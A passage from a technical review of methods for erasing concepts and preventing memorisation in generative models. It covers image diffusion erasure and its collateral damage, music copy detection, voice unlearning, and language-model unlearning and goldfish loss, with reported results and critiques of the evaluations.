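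The second finding is that narrower versions of an erased concept survive. After each of the six methods removed "bird", the model still drew a red bird. Erasing a whole category also had little effect on its members. After ESD erased "vehicle", the model still produced vehicles for 94% of prompts that named a particular kind, compared with 96% before. In seven of the eleven categories, the rate stayed above 80% for every method. A developer who erases a film studio's name therefore shouldn't expect its characters to disappear.

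Erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. When Saha and colleagues erased every combination of size, colour and material for couches at once, the models still drew couches. But a long series of edits also creates more chances to damage neighbouring concepts.

Third, attributes leak onto other objects. Saha and colleagues erased an object, then prompted for it with an attribute and alongside a second object. When asked for a wooden bench and a bird, for example, the edited models often left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. The unedited model already made this kind of mistake in 35% of cases, and erasure raised the rate to between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). The word "wooden" is still in the prompt when the bench goes missing, and maps of the model's internal activity show the word's influence moving from the bench to the bird. A test that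 checked only for benches would count the picture as a success, and a test that checked only for a bird might too.

### Entanglement

Why do some erasures do so much more damage than others? Wang and colleagues propose that it depends on how much the model's internal activity for the erased concept overlaps with its activity for other concepts. They call this entanglement and score it from 0 to 1:

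1. Put the concept's name into 50 prompt templates. Halfway through generation, record the activity of one cross-attention layer for each prompt, averaged over the picture.
2. Do the same for ten plausible neighbours and three unrelated concepts. Keep the neighbours whose average activity is close to the target's.
3. Take the median distance between two of the target's own recordings as a radius.
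4. Count the share of the target's recordings that have a neighbour's recording within that radius.

A score of 0.89 for "dog" means that 89% of the dog recordings are as close to a recording for a labrador, beagle or similar breed as two dog recordings typically are to each other.

Wang and colleagues compared 13 erasure methods on five targets. To score preservation, they took each neighbouring concept's recognition rate after the edit as a percentage of its rate before, then averaged these percentages, so 100 means no damage. When results were averaged over the five targets, no method both removed the target from more than 90% of pictures whose prompts named it and scored above 80 on preservation. UCE scored 88.6 on preservation but removed the target from only 80.6% of pictures. TRUST, which tries to change only the neurons tied to the target, removed it from 94.2% but scored 76.4 on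 preservation.

STEREO was the harshest method, with 99.8% removal and a preservation score of 18.0. It searches for other inputs that still produce the erased concept, then suppresses everything in the range those inputs cover. Wang and colleagues also ran it on five other targets.

| Erased concept | Entanglement | Preservation score (STEREO) | Some of the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | fortress, palace, cathedral |
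| Snake | 0.37 | 25.1 | cobra, python, boa |
| Fish | 0.52 | 23.2 | salmon, trout, eel |
| Tree | 0.63 | 26.6 | oak, pine, maple |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 19.2 | monarch butterfly, moth |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | kitten, tiger, lynx |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | mare, donkey, zebra |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | grizzly, panda, koala |
| Car | 0.83 | 16.0 | sedan, van, convertible |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | labrador, beagle, puppy |

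Wang and colleagues explain the fall from 31.96 for castle to 1.81 for dog by how much each concept overlaps with its neighbours. STEREO disrupts a broad region of activity around the erased concept. Labradors and beagles are almost entirely inside the dog region, so little of them survives, while palaces and cathedrals are mostly outside the castle region. Direct measurements are consistent with this explanation, as erasing "dog" moved the neighbours' internal activity by 257 units on average, compared with 76 for "castle".

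An obvious objection is that labradors are dogs, so a model that had truly lost the concept of a dog should lose labradors too, and the score of 1.81 mostly reflects that intended loss. Saha and colleagues would count a surviving labrador as a failed erasure, while Wang and colleagues count a missing one as damage, so the same model would score well on one benchmark and badly on the other. Shi and colleagues name standardised evaluation as an open problem in this field.

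Cats make a fairer comparison with castles, because four of the five neighbours (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah) are different animals from a house cat. Cat's entanglement score is almost three times castle's, but its preservation score is only four points lower. On the other hand, all of the snake's neighbours are snakes, just as all of the dog's are dogs, but far more of the snakes were preserved. That suggests overlap matters even when all the neighbours are kinds of the target, although the unedited model drew so few recognisable snake species that the snake result is shaky. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between entanglement and preservation is about −0.8.

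Entanglement doesn't explain why STEREO did so much damage when it removed castles. SEOT removed them from 98% of pictures with a preservation score of 98, and AdvUnlearn removed them from all pictures with a score of 83, so most of that damage was unnecessary. Among the targets for which Wang and colleagues report individual results, only castle and snake, the two least entangled concepts, had a method that exceeded both 90% removal and a preservation score of 80. A developer can calculate a concept's entanglement score before editing the model, so it could serve as a rough warning that a clean edit will be difficult.

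The score is only a rough measure, because it depends on where and when it is taken. For "castle", it is 0.77 a fifth of the way through generation but 0.27 halfway through. In SDXL, a larger model, it is 0.72. The ranking of the concepts is more stable than their scores. Wang and colleagues also did not test artistic styles, real people or harmful content, which developers most often want to remove.

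They also offer a proof that the trade-off is unavoidable. Let ε be the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, κ the true overlap that the score estimates, and L the most that the chance of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement in the model's activity. To bring that chance from 1 down to ε, an edit must move the activity by at least (1 − ε)/L. Since a share κ of the target's region also belongs to other concepts, their activity moves too, on average by at least

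κ · (1 − ε) / L

If L is 0.174, as Wang and colleagues estimate, and ε is limited to 5%, that is about 4.9 units for dog and 1.5 for castle.

The experiments are better evidence for the trade-off than the theorem, whose proof relies on an assumption that is hard to accept as stated. The proof assumes that if 89% of the dog region overlaps with other concepts, then at least 89% of prompts for other concepts fall in that overlap. This might be roughly true if the other concepts are all dog breeds, but it can't be true of prompts about violins and volcanoes. The bound also gives only a minimum for how much the activity changes, and the activity for a neighbouring concept can change without spoiling its picture, as the results for cat suggest.

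### Avoiding a concept and no longer holding it

A model that no longer draws a horse when asked may have lost the ability to draw horses, or it may only have lost the link between the word and the picture. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case removal, in which the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept by any method. It calls the second avoidance, in which the prompt leads the model to produce something else but the knowledge stays in the weights.

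Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artists' styles with seven methods. Given ordinary prompts, every edited model produced the erased concept in less than 5% of pictures, so all of them would have passed the usual test. Lu and colleagues then tried several ways of bringing the concept back. The table shows the results of the generally strongest one and how often each model could still draw unrelated concepts.

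| Method | Erased concept recovered | Unrelated concepts recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention layers only | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD, whole image network | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

The unedited model drew the erased concepts in about 78% of pictures, so UCE had left them almost intact. This fits how UCE works. Like the lighter form of ESD, it changes only the layers through which the prompt affects the image, and leaves most of the weights that produce the image unchanged. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a model to draw the concept more often, then applies the opposite change to the weights.

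Methods that resisted recovery generally did more damage to unrelated concepts, but the amount of damage for a given gain in resistance varied. Applying ESD to the whole image network halved recovery compared with the lighter form and lowered performance on unrelated concepts by only one percentage point. With STEREO, that performance was nearly 18 points lower than with full-network ESD.

The two categories are also not clear-cut. With STEREO, the concept returned 6% of the time in the test above but 21% of the time in another, and a few concepts that stayed erased under stronger tests came back in a weaker one. Failing to recover a concept therefore doesn't prove that it is gone. Lu and colleagues recommend using several unrelated tests and looking at what a model draws in place of the concept. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to draw one closely related substitute,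 while those edited with ESD drew a wider variety of pictures.

Whether avoidance is good enough depends on who has the weights. A company that runs its own image service and wants to stop ordinary requests from producing a cartoon character could reasonably choose avoidance, since it keeps more of the model's range. If anyone can download the model, avoidance offers very little protection, because a determined user can modify the weights directly.

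Removing a concept also makes it more important to know how far that concept extends. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch, and whether erasing Munch's should affect Van Gogh's. Current methods can't precisely control how far an erasure spreads. If the aim is to protect Van Gogh's own paintings, losing Munch's style is clearly unintended damage, but if the aim is to prevent a whole style of painting, some of that loss might be intended.

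### Protecting chosen neighbours

CARE, a method by Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tries to keep the neighbours safe during the edit itself. Like steering, it leaves the weights alone, so it doesn't remove knowledge in Lu and colleagues' sense. It builds on AdaVD, which records the vector t that the erased name contributes in each cross-attention layer and subtracts that direction from similar vectors in the user's prompt. The trouble is that Snoopy's vector contains some of what all cartoon characters share. Upman and colleagues therefore record the vectors b₁ to b_M of a few concepts to keep, called anchors, and subtract along a different direction:

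d = ((1/M) Σ bₘbₘᵀ + γI)⁻¹ t

This shrinks the parts of t that the anchors share and leaves the parts specific to the target. The setting γ controls how strongly CARE protects the anchors. When γ is very large, CARE is the same as AdaVD, and as γ approaches zero, CARE comes to protect the anchors fully.

In several tests, CARE erased the target concept more thoroughly than AdaVD and did less damage to other concepts. Upman and colleagues measured erasure with a CLIP score that compares each picture with the concept's name, and preservation with the FID between the original and edited models' pictures of other concepts. Lower is better for both. When they erased Bruce Lee, his CLIP score fell from 30.8 to 18.4 with CARE and to 20.7 with AdaVD. The FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD, so some of the damage AdaVD did wasn't necessary for erasure.

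Other results show that erasure is less complete when the erased concept overlaps with those being protected. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, CARE preserved other concepts better than AdaVD but erased Mickey less thoroughly, with a CLIP score of 22.6 against 19.9 (lower means more fully erased). In a smaller test, using concepts closely related to Bruce Lee as anchors raised his score from 17.2 to 22.9, because protecting them also protected part of what made him recognisable. With γ at 0.10 or below, he was barely erased.

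In the detailed results, FID alone doesn't establish whether CARE preserved SpongeBob. After CARE erased only Snoopy, SpongeBob's FID was better than with AdaVD, but its CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, half as large a drop as Snoopy's own. By that measure, SpongeBob had become much harder to recognise. When CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey, however, SpongeBob scored 27.2, almost the same as in the unedited model. It would be strange for a larger edit to do less harm, so one of the numbers may be a mistake.

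The earlier example with two-number embeddings can be extended to show how protecting one neighbour can hurt another. Horse is at (1, 0), donkey is at (0.8, 0.6), and a new concept, zebra, is at (0.8, −0.6). Removing the horse direction completely moves donkey and zebra by 0.8 each. If donkey is an anchor with full protection, it doesn't move, but zebra moves by 0.96. Horse ends up at (0.64, 0.48), a weaker version of donkey. A real layer has hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room to protect one neighbour without harming another. An anchor can also protect unlisted concepts that share its features.

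CARE therefore removes the avoidable part of the trade-off. For the rest, the developer must choose between leaving the target partly recognisable and damaging neighbours that the anchors don't represent. A developer who wants to protect other painters while erasing one will probably choose anchors such as Picasso and Monet. A little-known artist with a style close to the erased one is unlikely to be among the anchors or in the test that checks for damage.

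## Experiments with music and voices

Developers can steer or retrain audio generators in much the same ways as image generators. The main difficulty with music is recognising a copy, since a tune is still the same tune when its instruments, key and tempo change. Voices are easier to compare, but protecting one person's voice may affect other people who sound similar.

### Anti-memorisation guidance

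Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models Through Anti-Memorization Guidance*, applied a steering method from image generation to Stable Audio Open, a diffusion model that makes music and sound effects from a text description. The model's training recordings are public, so a program can compare an unfinished output with them. At each of 100 denoising steps, the program does the following:

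1. It predicts the finished recording and computes its CLAP embedding.
2. It finds the training recording with the closest embedding and calculates σ, the cosine similarity between the two.
3. If σ exceeds a threshold, which varies between 0.4 and 0.5 during generation, it adds three corrections. Otherwise it does nothing.

The first correction, despecification, reduces the influence of the user's prompt, because a very detailed prompt can lead the model to reproduce one training recording. The second, caption deduplication, uses the closest recording's caption as a negative prompt. The third, dissimilarity guidance, changes the sound in the direction that reduces σ fastest.

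The model normally multiplies the prompt's pull by 7. Despecification subtracts s₁ from that number, and caption deduplication pushes away from the other caption with strength s₂:

s₁ = min(6σ, 6) and s₂ = min(6σ, 6 − s₁)

If σ is 0.7, then s₁ is 4.2 and s₂ is 1.8. The first correction lowers the prompt's multiplier to 2.8. If the closest recording's caption is the same as the prompt, the second correction lowers it to 1, so the prompt still influences the output but without the usual amplification.

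Messina and colleagues grouped 6,000 of the training recordings by similarity and chose the 60 most likely to trigger memorisation. MERT, in the table below, is an embedding model trained on music. The steering did not use it.

| Guidance | CLAP similarity to training data | MERT similarity to training data | Match to prompt | Fréchet audio distance (MERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 4.27 |
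| Despecification only | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 4.15 |
| Caption deduplication only | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 3.94 |
| Dissimilarity only | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.55 |
| All three | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 2.57 |

The match to the prompt fell by more than half, although Messina and colleagues write in their abstract that the method does not compromise "semantic alignment". They acknowledge this trade-off in their discussion. Dissimilarity guidance accounted for nearly all of the reduction in CLAP similarity. Adding the other two corrections reduced it by only another 0.01 and lowered the match to the prompt from 0.20 to 0.14.

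Using CLAP to measure the match to the prompt as well may exaggerate the loss. A recording and its caption tend to lie close together in CLAP's embedding space, so steering away from the recording also steers away from the caption, even if a listener would think the new music fits the description. The fall in CLAP similarity is also weak evidence that the music resembles the recording less, because the steering directly reduces that score. MERT similarity fell much less, and it is hard to say whether 0.89 is still close without a typical MERT score for two unrelated recordings.

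Audio quality seemed to improve. The Fréchet audio distance and one newer quality score both fell, while another got slightly worse, rising from 17.2 to 18.3. Messina and colleagues find the improvement surprising and suggest that the unsteered model's copies were repetitive, so more varied outputs came closer to the 6,000 reference recordings. If so, the improvement might not carry over to ordinary prompts, which don't lead the model to copy.

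Collateral loss would appear on ordinary prompts, but the experiment didn't include any chosen to test for it. Kim and colleagues found that CLAP tends to match unrelated parts with a similar timbre, so a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5 might often trigger steering for original music.

### How copying depends on the training set

The need for such steering depends on how much the model copies without it. Bralios and colleagues compared three versions of their generator of everyday sounds, trained on 1,000, 5,000 and about 45,000 clips, and prompted each with its own training captions. With 1,000 clips, over 90% of the outputs were almost identical to training clips. With 5,000, the two search methods together found 57 copies, or about 1% of the outputs. With 45,000, each method found only around a dozen possible copies. The last two counts are minimums because nobody listened to the clips that neither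 method flagged.

All three versions were trained for the same number of steps, so each clip in the smallest set came up about 45 times as often as each clip in the largest. Repetition may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all of it, because Bonnaire and colleagues found that models began copying face photographs later when the training set was larger, even when the model saw every photograph at every step. Either way, a developer who filters data by replacing a huge music collection with a small licensed one, and trains for just as long, could end up with a model that copies the licensed recordings more.

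Bralios and colleagues conclude that comparing spectrograms detects copying more reliably than comparing CLAP embeddings. The clearest evidence is from the model trained on 1,000 clips, where spectrogram scores separated copies from ordinary resemblance better than CLAP scores did. With larger training sets, the spectrogram method found only slightly more copies than CLAP did. The method also depends on sounds lining up in time and pitch, so it is better at detecting a repeated sneeze than a song copied in another key.

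The input can matter as much as the training set. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, one generated part reproduced a training recording that nobody had supplied as an input. The copy reappeared each time they regenerated the part from eight different random starting points, but never after they removed the accompanying instruments from the input. The accompaniment had triggered the copy, much as a detailed prompt can. A test that uses only loose descriptions could easily miss a copy like this.

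### The same tune in a new arrangement

*MelodySim* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of 17 plagiarism lawsuits in which melody took priority, followed by the overall impression of the music. Neither CLAP nor a spectrogram isolates melody. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) isolates it for a model that generates written notes. It turns each melody into a string of symbols and scores two melodies by the fewest changes needed to turn one string into the other. A generated song counts as memorised if its melody is very close to one training melody and noticeably further from the next closest. That rule could miss a copy of a song that appears twice in the training data, such as an original and a cover.

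Recordings are harder, because the program must find the tune within the sound. Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*, built a test from 70 real plagiarism disputes. They had three generators remake the disputed 20-second passages, using text prompts unrelated to the original style, and put any vocals back with altered pitch and speed. They then checked whether CLEWS, a network trained to recognise different versions of a song, placed each variant within a set distance of its source. They also trained a classifier on the differences between the CLEWS embeddings, along with summary scores.

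| Variant of the passage | Found by distance | Found by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original at another pitch or speed | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Disputed human version | 30.6% | 86.5% |
| AI version | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| AI version at another pitch or speed | 10.3% | 50.0% |

These results count against the steering methods described so far, which rely mainly on distance. A shield around each protected song, with this embedding and this threshold, would have missed 85% of the AI versions. A larger shield would catch more of them but also block more unrelated music. The classifier did better because it used the direction an embedding had moved as well as the distance. However, a quarter of the tracks it flagged as AI versions were false alarms, and its training examples came from the same three generators as the test, so it might do worse on music from a new generator.

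Some of the misses may not be mistakes, because Koutsikos and colleagues counted every AI version as derived from its source, whether or not a listener would still hear the original in it. In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people with musical expertise which of two excerpts, if either, matched a third in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre. Judgments like these could show which misses were mistakes. The experts agreed with one another to a measurable degree, but the computed similarity scores agreed with them only in part. Tests of a constraint against resembling known songs should therefore include listeners who judge melody separately from timbre.

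Lyrics are another source of resemblance. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the song generator ACE-Step lyrics by 100 artists without naming them. A simple classifier identified the right artist from the model's internal activity for 34% of songs, against 1% by chance. It was right for 11% when given only the finished audio, so some of the association between lyrics and artist reached the music. Blocking artists' names in prompts would not remove this association. Modrzejewski and colleagues add that filters that check lyrics as written do not catch everything that sounds like those lyrics.

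### Teacher-guided unlearning of voices

Kim and colleagues developed teacher-guided unlearning for voices in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. They worked with VoiceBox, a speech model trained to reconstruct a hidden part of a recording from the transcript and the surrounding speech. To imitate someone, the model treats the user's clip of that person as the surrounding speech and continues in the same voice.

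Kim and colleagues chose ten speakers to protect from imitation. They first retrained the model from scratch without those speakers' recordings, but the similarity of its output to their voices barely fell, from 0.708 to 0.687. The model had learned to imitate voices in general, so it needed only a clip of a speaker's voice to imitate it.

Teacher-guided unlearning instead changes how the model responds to a protected speaker's clip:

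1. Make two copies of the original model. One, the teacher, stays fixed, and the other, the student, undergoes further training.
2. Give the teacher a sentence but no clip. It reads the sentence in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from.
3. Give the student the same sentence with a protected speaker's clip, and train it to produce the teacher's recording.
4. For other speakers' clips, continue the ordinary gap-filling training, so that the student still imitates them.

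The teacher gives the student examples of the right words, with the right timing, in somebody else's voice, because natural recordings of two people rarely match this closely. An alternative method joined a protected speaker's recording to another person's real speech, but it did much more damage to the imitation of other voices. The random starting noise also gives the student a new target voice each time, so there is no fixed change for anyone to reverse.

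The table shows speaker similarity and word error rate, the percentage of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong. None of the other speakers were in the training data, so their scores show whether the model can still imitate new voices.

| Method | Similarity, protected speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors, protected | Word errors, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
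| Retraining without the speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Reversed training on the speakers | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Joining real recordings | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

For comparison, two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people scored 0.09, with the middle half of scores between 0.02 and 0.17. So after unlearning, the model's imitation of a protected speaker resembled that speaker about as much as a different person's voice would. Twenty-five listeners agreed, rating the resemblance 1.28 on average on a five-point scale, down from 4.44 before unlearning.

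For other speakers, similarity fell by 2.8%, though Kim and colleagues give the figure as 2.6% in their conclusion. When they repeated the experiment with a model trained on another speech collection, similarity for other speakers fell by 10%, from 0.610 to 0.548.

The model's range also narrowed a little. Kim and colleagues had it generate speech without a clip and measured how far the output was from real recordings, using the Fréchet speech distance, a counterpart of FID. Two halves of the real collection were 164.4 apart. The original model scored 170.2 and the treated one 177.8, so the excess over that baseline more than doubled. The score reflects both quality and variety, but word errors did not increase, so garbled speech is an unlikely explanation.

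Kim and colleagues trained the treated model on the protected speakers again to see whether it could relearn their voices. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, it imitated them as well as it had before the unlearning, but it became poor at imitating anyone else. One minute per speaker wasn't enough for it to relearn their voices. The researchers argue that someone with 15 minutes of audio could train an ordinary speech model on it anyway. Still, the unlearning offers little protection to people with long recordings online once anyone can download the weights.

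### The spk-ZRF score

Low similarity alone doesn't show that the replacement voice varies. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed spk-ZRF, short for speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting. For each test sentence, they generate speech from the treated model with the clip and from the original model without one. They convert the two speaker embeddings into probability distributions, Pᵢ and Qᵢ, and compute

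spk-ZRF = 1 − (1/n) Σ JSD(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A score near 1 means the treated model's voices are close to the random ones. For protected speakers, the score rose from 0.846 to 0.871, and for other speakers it stayed at 0.857.

The range is narrow, since the original model scores 0.846 while imitating the speakers well. The score is also flawed because it could give a better result to a model that always used the same average voice than to one that drew a new random voice each time. Suppose a voice were a single number, and random voices had a variance of 1. The average squared distance from the comparison voice would be 2 for the random model but only 1 for the unchanging one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves much like a squared distance when distributions are close, so the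 same could happen with this score. A more direct test would be to generate many replacements for the same protected speaker and measure how similar they are to each other. Kim and colleagues do map the embeddings for eight speakers, and the replacement voices are scattered and mixed together.

### Steering only for people who opt out

Teacher-guided unlearning requires more training whenever someone new asks for protection. TruS, the system that Lee and colleagues built on the speech model F5-TTS, leaves the weights alone and steers only when the clip comes from someone on an opt-out list. It averages the model's internal activity over 30 other speakers, then finds the direction S (a vector of length 1) in which the opted-out speaker differs from that average. During generation it changes the activity X to

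X − 1.2 (X · S) S

An activity of 10 along S becomes −2, so the correction slightly overshoots zero. TruS applies the correction only in the layers and at the steps where the speaker differs most from the average.

For ten speakers in the model's training data, similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477, close to the 0.488 for the ten unseen speakers, so the protection seems not to depend on whether the model trained on the speaker. But for unseen speakers, the word error rate rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. On a collection of acted emotional speech, the emotion of the original clip mostly survived.

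Lee and colleagues also ran the method that joins real recordings, and it reduced similarity to 0.106 for the speakers in the training data, so unrelated voices can score about that low. By this measure, TruS, with a similarity of 0.488, moved the voice only about a third of the way from imitation to an unrelated voice.

Teacher-guided unlearning did worse on F5-TTS than on VoiceBox. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity was still 0.510 for protected speakers and had fallen from 0.678 to 0.549 for others. Lee and colleagues, who ran the F5-TTS test, were comparing the method with their own and may not have found its best settings. Even so, the small loss on VoiceBox may not carry over to other models. Lee and colleagues also describe existing unlearning methods as limited to speakers in the training data, but Kim and colleagues removed a speaker who was not in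 VoiceBox's training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186.

TruS appears to do no harm to other speakers because Lee and colleagues reuse the original model's scores for them. Reusing those scores is correct if the program always knows whose clip it has received. In a real service, it would have to identify the speaker from the clip, and the experiments don't measure how often it would be wrong.

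### People who sound like a protected speaker

Some people sound very much like someone who has opted out. They might be relatives, or people who rely on synthetic speech after losing their own voices. Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one person could restrict others with similar voices. To test this, they selected clips from other speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a protected speaker's recording. When the model imitated these other speakers, teacher-guided unlearning reduced its similarity to their own voices only from 0.637 to 0.622, about the same small loss as for everyone else. The other unlearning methods they tried reduced similarity by between 0.226 and 0.321.

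This is good evidence that the model learned something narrower than "avoid voices of this general type". But a score of 0.40 is well below the 0.66 that two recordings of the same person typically get, so the test provides little evidence about the closest sound-alikes. The model could also have lost the ability to imitate a few people without much effect on the average.

Lee and colleagues did not test sound-alikes. TruS's effect on them would depend on how it recognises opted-out speakers. If it used the similarity scores from the VoiceBox experiments with a threshold of 0.57, it would fail to recognise a protected person about a quarter of the time, because a quarter of same-person pairs score lower than that. With a lower threshold, it would recognise protected people more often but would also affect more sound-alikes. False matches would become more common as the list of protected people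 grew. If the chance of a false match with any one entry is 1 in 100,000, about 10% of strangers would wrongly match someone on a list of 10,000 people.

If a model spares sound-alikes and can still imitate a singer's sister perfectly, someone could use the sister's clip to make speech that passes for the singer. Avoiding collateral loss for the sister then allows displacement for the singer, so no threshold can fully satisfy both of them.

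A better test would start with people whom listeners actually confuse with the protected speakers, such as siblings and professional impressionists, along with a control group of people with the same accent, age and sex who sound different. It would then measure:

- how many sound-alikes lose their own voice, compared with the control group
- how often the protected voice gets through in new recordings, including phone calls, whispering and emotional speech
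- how often people who know the protected speaker mistake speech made from a sound-alike's clip for that speaker

For TruS, the test should include the step that recognises speakers, and should vary the length of the opt-out list and the recognition threshold. Plotting missed speakers against wrongly altered voices would show a developer how many people who are not on the list have their voices altered for each additional person the system protects.

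## Experiments that train language models against known passages and phrases

A program can compare two texts word by word, but not two tunes or two voices. Developers can therefore train a language model directly against particular passages, although the model needs most of the words in those passages for other purposes.

### Lowering the probability of a text

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make −log P small, where P is the probability the model gives to the next token of a training text. For a token that the model should avoid, there are two simple ways to reverse this:

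- gradient ascent makes log P small
- unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020 to stop models from repeating themselves, makes −log(1 − P) small

Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent both reduce P, the probability that the model gives an unwanted token, but they behave differently once P is low. The model calculates P from a score for each token. Unlikelihood training pushes the unwanted token's score down with a strength of P, and gradient ascent with a strength of 1 − P. As P falls from 90% to 1%, the push from unlikelihood training weakens from 0.9 to 0.01, while the push from gradient ascent grows from 0.1 to 0.99. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model has already stopped producing. It also has no end point, because it minimizes log P, which keeps falling as P approaches zero. Log P is about −7 when P is one in a thousand and about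 −14 when P is one in a million.

The same weights produce all of a model's text, so this endless push ruins the rest of its output too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed this in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) using TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They tried to make a model that had learned about all 200 forget some of them. With gradient ascent alone, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. The forgetting score also got worse after a brief improvement, because it compares the model with one that never learned about those authors, which would still write proper sentences. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but the right moment to stop varied from task to task without a clear pattern.

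Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, weakens the push as it succeeds. If P is now the probability of a whole answer and P₀ is its probability under the original model, NPO minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

This multiplies the push from gradient ascent by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is P/P₀. At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1. If β is 0.1 and the answer has become ten billion times less likely, the multiplier is 0.18. A 50-token answer becomes that unlikely when each token becomes only 37% less likely.

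NPO slows the damage but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. In their experiments, NPO combined with ordinary training on a retain set was the only method that made the model forget 10% of the authors while keeping most of its general performance.

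The model gave fluent but false answers about an author it had been trained to forget. A model that had never learned about the author might do the same, so this counts as success on TOFU. But if the author were a real person, the developer would have replaced private facts with invented ones. Real books may also be harder to remove than TOFU's authors, because the model learned about those authors only in a short round of extra training.

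### The goldfish loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, try to prevent memorisation in the first place. Their goldfish loss is the ordinary training objective with some tokens left out:

−(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for about one token in every k and 1 for the others, and |G| is the number of tokens for which Gᵢ is 1. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but it is not trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage later, it has to guess each skipped token.

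Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 99.9% and correctly guesses a token skipped in training 95% of the time. After ordinary training, it would reproduce 256 tokens perfectly in 77% of attempts. If training skipped every third token, the model would succeed in about 1%. For 16 tokens, the probability falls only from 98% to 75%, so the method does little to protect a single line of a song.

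The program has to skip the same tokens whenever a passage recurs, or the model would eventually learn all of them. It therefore decides whether to skip a token by applying a fixed formula, called a hash, to the tokens just before it. Using too few preceding tokens could also keep the model from learning common phrases. With seven, it might never learn that "Power" completes the name of the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. Hans and colleagues suggest 13, since sequences that long rarely recur by chance.

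Researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. They also trained smaller models on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. With k at 3 or 4, these models reproduced the passages about as poorly as a model that had never seen them, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

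Training takes longer, because with k = 4 a model must read 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Hans and colleagues could often tell which passages had been in the model's training data, so it still holds traces of them.

The goldfish loss also works on larger models. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 8 billion weights was trained on passages repeated 128 times. After ordinary training, most passages had a ROUGE-L score above 0.95, where 1 is a complete copy. With the goldfish loss, all stayed below 0.4, even though it skipped only 2% of the tokens. The model also did better on several benchmarks than the ordinarily trained one.

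*Apertus* (2025) describes an open model with 70 billion weights, trained with the goldfish loss on about 15 trillion tokens. Passages that appeared up to 128 times in training scored about 0.18 on ROUGE-L, the same as passages the model had never seen. When the model always wrote its most probable next token, it fell into loops, which could have hidden some copying. Ordinary random sampling removed the loops but left the scores unchanged.

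Of 10,672 test passages, 22 still scored 0.7 or higher. All came from famous works, including Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works appear across the web in slightly different forms. A single extra line break changes the hash, so the program skips different tokens in different copies, and the model can learn the whole text by combining the copies. Popular song lyrics would probably have the same problem, since many websites print them with different line breaks.

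*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) trains models on many versions of a passage, each with different tokens replaced at random. No version contains a long unbroken stretch of the original, but together they contain all of it.

### Near-copies

A developer who can't retrain a model can block exact copies while the model generates text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a program that does this, called MemFree, and described it in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list. If so, the model has to use another token.

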